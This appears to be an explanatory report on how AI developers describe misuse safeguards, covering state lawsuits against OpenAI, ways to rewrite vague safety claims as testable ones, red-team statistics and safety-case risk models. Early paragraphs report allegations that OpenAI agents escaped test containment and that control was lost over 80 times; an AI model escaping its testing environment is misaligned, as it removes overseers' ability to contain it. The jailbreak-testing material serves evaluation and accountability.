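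Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and vulnerable people. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "no system is perfect" and pointed to its parental controls and other protections. The reply is a fair defence of imperfect safeguards, but it doesn't answer a charge that the company described the product as safer than it knew it to be.

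California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, deals most closely with safeguard claims. The California Attorney General's Office had announced a subpoena in September as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public it had "appropriate safeguards", including robust monitoring and secure testing environments. The state calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

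These assurances were about containing models during tests, when OpenAI removes many of the protections in its public products. The case therefore won't directly decide whether those products' misuse safeguards work. But developers also use "appropriate" and "robust" to describe misuse safeguards. If OpenAI argues that those words are too vague to be false, the court may have to decide whether a promise of appropriate safeguards is puffery or a claim that evidence can contradict.

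The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The attorney general may have preferred the older competition law because it has no good-faith exception and doesn't require a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits.

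OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The first argument may be true, but a shared problem doesn't make one company's description of its own controls accurate. The second is stronger because openness after an incident counts in a company's favor, but the state says OpenAI has refused to give details of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested any of the allegations.

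## Rewriting a claim so that it can be tested

A court in California may have to decide whether a developer that used the words "appropriate safeguards" promised anything definite. Developers can avoid such disputes by deciding, before they write a claim, what result would show it to be false. Rewriting a claim mostly means filling in the eight slots described earlier, such as the attacker and the threshold. But a developer can fill them in only if it has done the testing, so some vague claims can't be rewritten until someone runs a better test.

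### Five steps before the sentence

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, put the work in this order:

1. State the requirement. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks only tells users how to behave. The institute turns it into a demand on the safeguards, which "must prevent users from being able to" carry out such attacks, and recommends naming the attackers and any assumptions.
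2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming of single safeguards and of all of them together. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan when to test again, because people will find new jailbreaks.
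5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are enough, show the explanation to outsiders for criticism, and publish a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

The steps don't include a pass mark. Read literally, a "must prevent" requirement fails as soon as one user succeeds, and no developer can promise that nobody will. The AI Security Institute took up this problem three months later in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which discusses what measures of safeguards to use and what thresholds to set on them for a given level of risk.

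### Three sentences rewritten

All the figures in the rewritten sentences below are invented, but a large developer could realistically run tests of this size.

#### Sufficiency

The original is "Our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk that Model X will help someone make a biological weapon." It doesn't say who the attackers are, what result would have been insufficient or how long the judgment holds. A testable version would be:

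> Before testing Model X, we decided not to release it if more than 1 of 20 testers succeeded, meaning that they got useful answers to at least 10 of 50 questions that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Each tester had a biology degree, experience with jailbreaks, an ordinary customer account and 80 hours to try. One succeeded. We will repeat the test every three months. If more than one tester succeeds, we will switch off advanced biology answers within 30 days.

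A second success in the original test would refute the claim that the model met the limit. The developer would break its promise if a second tester succeeded in a later round and the answers were still available after 30 days.

Critics could also argue that the limit is not strict enough. With one success among 20 testers, the true success rate for people like them could be as high as about 22%, which many readers would find alarming. The original sentence set no standard that critics could dispute in this way.

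#### Robustness

"Model X is robust to jailbreaks" leaves out the kind of misuse, the attacker's skill and time, and what counts as a jailbreak. It could become:

> We call a jailbreak universal if it gets working code for at least 25 of our 50 test requests. We hired five teams that had each found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in our previous model within 40 hours. With the same access and 40 hours on Model X, none found one. In the six months after release, we expect at most one of five more teams with the same record to succeed in 40 hours.

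The forecast is wrong if two of the next five teams succeed. Readers can tell in advance that a jailbreak taking 300 hours wouldn't refute it.

The teams' record matters because a test is informative only if weak safeguards would probably fail it and strong ones would probably pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with hypothetical percentages. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of breaking weak safeguards and a 10% chance of breaking strong ones. If the team doesn't break the safeguards, the odds that they are weak fall by a factor of nine. A developer might need a fixed set of about 4,400 prompts to learn as much, assuming that one prompt in 1,000 gets harmful help from a weak system and one in 2,000 from a strong one. But if the team would break 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, its failure tells the developer very little. Kaur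 also audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Five failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 45% for such teams, so they don't show that Model X is nearly unbreakable. The forecast therefore depends partly on the developer's judgment.

#### Comparison

"Model Y is much more robust than Model X" doesn't say whether both models faced the same attacks or how often either one failed. One possible replacement is:

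> We ran the same 1,000 attacks on Models X and Y, using attackers who had practiced on neither. We tried each attack once per model, with each product's normal safeguards on, and used the same grader for both. X gave prohibited help 120 times and Y 40 times. If others repeat this with 1,000 new attacks, we expect Y to give prohibited help at most half as often as X.

A repeat in which Y failed more than half as often as X would count against the claim. Y originally failed a third as often as X, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 47% if the two sets of results are independent, so the threshold of half leaves some room for chance.

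The rewritten claim specifies tries and grading because people often compare attack success rates that aren't comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them and each test measures its quantity accurately. They give the example of a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. It is a similar mistake to compare a test that gives each attack one try with a test that counts the best of several. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each independent try, it has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20. A developer who tested a model with 20 tries per attack, then tested the same model with one, could appear to have made it about 13 times as robust.

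Differences in setup are common in AI testing generally. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Most of these results presumably concern capabilities, but safeguard tests have even more settings to report.

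All three rewritten sentences also need to state the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block and which ways of offering the model the claim covers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting whether safeguards are adequate separately for each major way of offering a model. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were on for the public while they were off for its contractors.

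### From red-team hours to a level of risk

The sufficiency sentence doesn't explain why one success in 20 is acceptable. A developer could explain this in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as, roughly, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

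*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The top claim is that the model doesn't raise a certain class of risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it: that only one route to harm matters, that the safeguards and the company's responses keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place. These divide into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. One is that the safeguards in the test are a cautious stand-in for those in the product. Anthropic would have to show the same about testing Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5.

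The calculation begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). This gives a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The testers own no shares in the company and earn more if they succeed.

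The developer then estimates what the lost time does to real attackers. The yearly risk is

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change only p(t). Suppose an attacker needs r requests and can make Q a day with an unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) days. Then

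p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

so the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. The model's uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model contains the curve for the unguarded model, apparently a misprint.)

In an invented example, ten people a year try to make a weapon, and each gives up after 60 days. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success. With an unguarded model, the chance is 0.2% after 30 days and 0.5% after 60. If safeguards delay each attacker by 30 days, 60 days with the guarded model gets them only as far as 30 days with the unguarded one, so their chance is 0.2%. The expected number of successful attacks per year is 0.01 without AI, 0.05 with the unguarded model and 0.02 with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk by three-quarters, from 0.04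 to 0.01 attacks a year. They would be sufficient if the developer's limit were 0.02 extra attacks a year, but not if it were 0.005.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say some are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious figures. The right-hand column gives one way each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | One conversation gets an attacker past the only step they couldn't manage |
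| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | News of a capable model encourages more people to try |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share a jailbreak |
| AI changes the risk only through the time an attempt takes | The model supplies a skill the attacker would never have acquired |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They ask for whatever the safeguards block least |
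| Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day | Someone with a working jailbreak collects everything at once |

A separate simulation covers the case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers need time to use what they learn. The developer's rule is to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. But both periods are only illustrative, and the paper calls the method a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Anthropic has found that some repairs took longer than it had hoped. The method also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, because the attack could be over before the developer responds.

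The final number therefore deserves little trust by itself. The model is more useful for finding which guess the conclusion depends on. If doubling the assumed number of attempts takes the risk over the limit, the claim that the safeguards are sufficient depends on an estimate of how many people want to build a weapon, and readers should know that.

### Working backwards from a system card

When a developer doesn't publish its requirements, readers have to reconstruct them from its claims. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's August 2025 GPT-5 system card in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (2026). Two annotators collected the claims and identified the requirement each one seemed to address, then settled the final lists with a third expert. They found 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements.

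The researchers then drew what they call a justification diagram, which connects a conclusion to the strategies that support it and each strategy to its evidence. If the evidence is missing, the conclusion has no support. OpenAI's card never defined fairness, and the diagram for the requirement that GPT-5 be fair has only one conclusion, one strategy and one benchmark result.

Chemical and biological risk had much more support, with 29 of the 74 claims, but half of the evidence in that diagram concerned safeguards. The case for chemical risk consisted of a single threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while the case for biological risk had three further strategies. OpenAI discussed both risks in one section, so a reader could easily assume the evidence for both was equally strong.

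The study also shows how unreliable the reconstruction can be. The annotators worded the chemical and biological requirement as "little to no" capability, yet evidence about safeguards can't show that a model lacks a capability, only that users can't easily reach it. They also wrote a requirement that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope, although OpenAI's framework tracks self-improvement as a danger. These may be mistakes, but readers wouldn't have to guess if OpenAI had stated its requirements. The study covers one card, so it can't show how other developers would compare.

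### Which reasons justify silence about the standard

The strongest reason for leaving details out of a claim is that they help attackers. This justifies keeping methods secret, but it rarely justifies withholding results or pass marks. An exception is a number that attackers could use directly. If a company bans users after five flagged requests, an attacker who knows this will stop at four.

Keeping the 50 questions secret also prevents a developer from training its classifiers to block those questions and little else. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have their developer avoid training on the red team's requests, apart from routine patching. A developer can still publish the pass mark.

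Some evidence suggests that developers leave out more detail than safety requires. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included useful details missing from the others. If one company could safely publish a detail, the others probably could have published the equivalent. However, the comparison covered tests of dangerous capabilities, not safeguards.

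FAR.AI has published a standard for other organizations' safeguards. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) pairs this "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with test results for models from several developers, and the models' robustness varied substantially. The tests cover only widely accessible jailbreaks, so a good result is little evidence that a model can withstand skilled attackers. They still show that an organization can publish a standard and results without waiting for the industry to agree.

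Another objection is that numbers suggest more accuracy than the science allows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends no ideal combination of safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) because measuring their resilience is still "an active research area". This is a good reason not to announce that a model adds exactly 0.01 attacks a year, but a developer could give a range or explain its main guesses instead. The pass mark is a decision about what result the company would accept, which it makes in some form whenever it releases a model. Since that decision isn't an estimate, the objection doesn't justify hiding it.

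Specific statements also create legal exposure, since a regulator can check a number more easily than the word "robust". Keeping claims vague for this reason protects only the company, and the same reasoning would excuse withholding every criterion, including those that are useless to attackers.

Finally, conditions change after release, so a claim about June's classifiers may be false by September. A company might reasonably worry that people will keep quoting the outdated claim. It can address this by including a date, a version and an expiry date in the claim.

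### A reviewer who publishes only a verdict

A developer could show the full evidence to an independent reviewer, who would then publish only whether the safeguards passed. In comments on draft US guidance, the advocacy group CDT (2025) recommended that developers give independent evaluators access to models before release, with protections for sensitive information. Independent review suits biology especially well because a reviewer can judge whether the test questions represent the real dangers without describing those dangers to anyone else.

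However, if a different organization says only that the safeguards are "adequate", readers still have to take the claim on trust. Anthropic left readers in that position when it reported that government researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

A useful verdict could still be short. For example, a reviewer might write, "On 1 April the company gave us its limit for Model X. In May we tested version 3 of the safeguards for 400 hours with customer access, and they met the limit." The limit should be public unless publishing it would help attackers. The reviewer also needs to say who paid for the work and whether the reviewer was free to publish a failure. If reviewers can publish only good news, their silence about a model could mean that its safeguards failed or that nobody asked them to test it.

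### How a precise sentence can still mislead

A developer can report a narrow test accurately and still let readers think it was a broad one. Suppose Model Y's safeguards fail against 40 of 1,000 attacks, each tried once, and its developer writes in the launch post that the model "blocks 96% of attacks". The figure is correct for that test, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results can change significantly with the composition of the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. A headline figure should therefore include the limit that matters most, as in "96% of single-try attacks".

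The choice of baseline can make the same result look alarming or trivial. Suppose novices complete 20% of a dangerous task with a search engine, 38% with a company's old model and 40% with its new one. The company can correctly say that the new model adds two percentage points over the old one, while a critic can correctly say that it doubles what people achieve with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-team studies rarely measure what people could do with conventional tools, so readers often can't make the second comparison. The developer should report both comparisons.

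An exact definition can also measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule and get the same count, but the count would have nothing to do with safety. More realistically, a developer might count any answer that begins with a refusal as safe, even if the model goes on to help.

A threshold chosen after the test is the hardest problem to detect from outside. Suppose 3 of 20 testers break a model, and the company then announces that its threshold for passing was at most 3. Readers could not tell this claim from one whose threshold was set beforehand. In medicine, researchers have to register their trials in advance to address this problem, and Kaur argues that a laboratory can likewise calculate what a test will entitle it to claim before running it. A developer could publish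 its threshold with a date, or give it to a reviewer, before the first tester starts work. It should also report every completed round, so that readers can tell whether it repeated the test until it passed.
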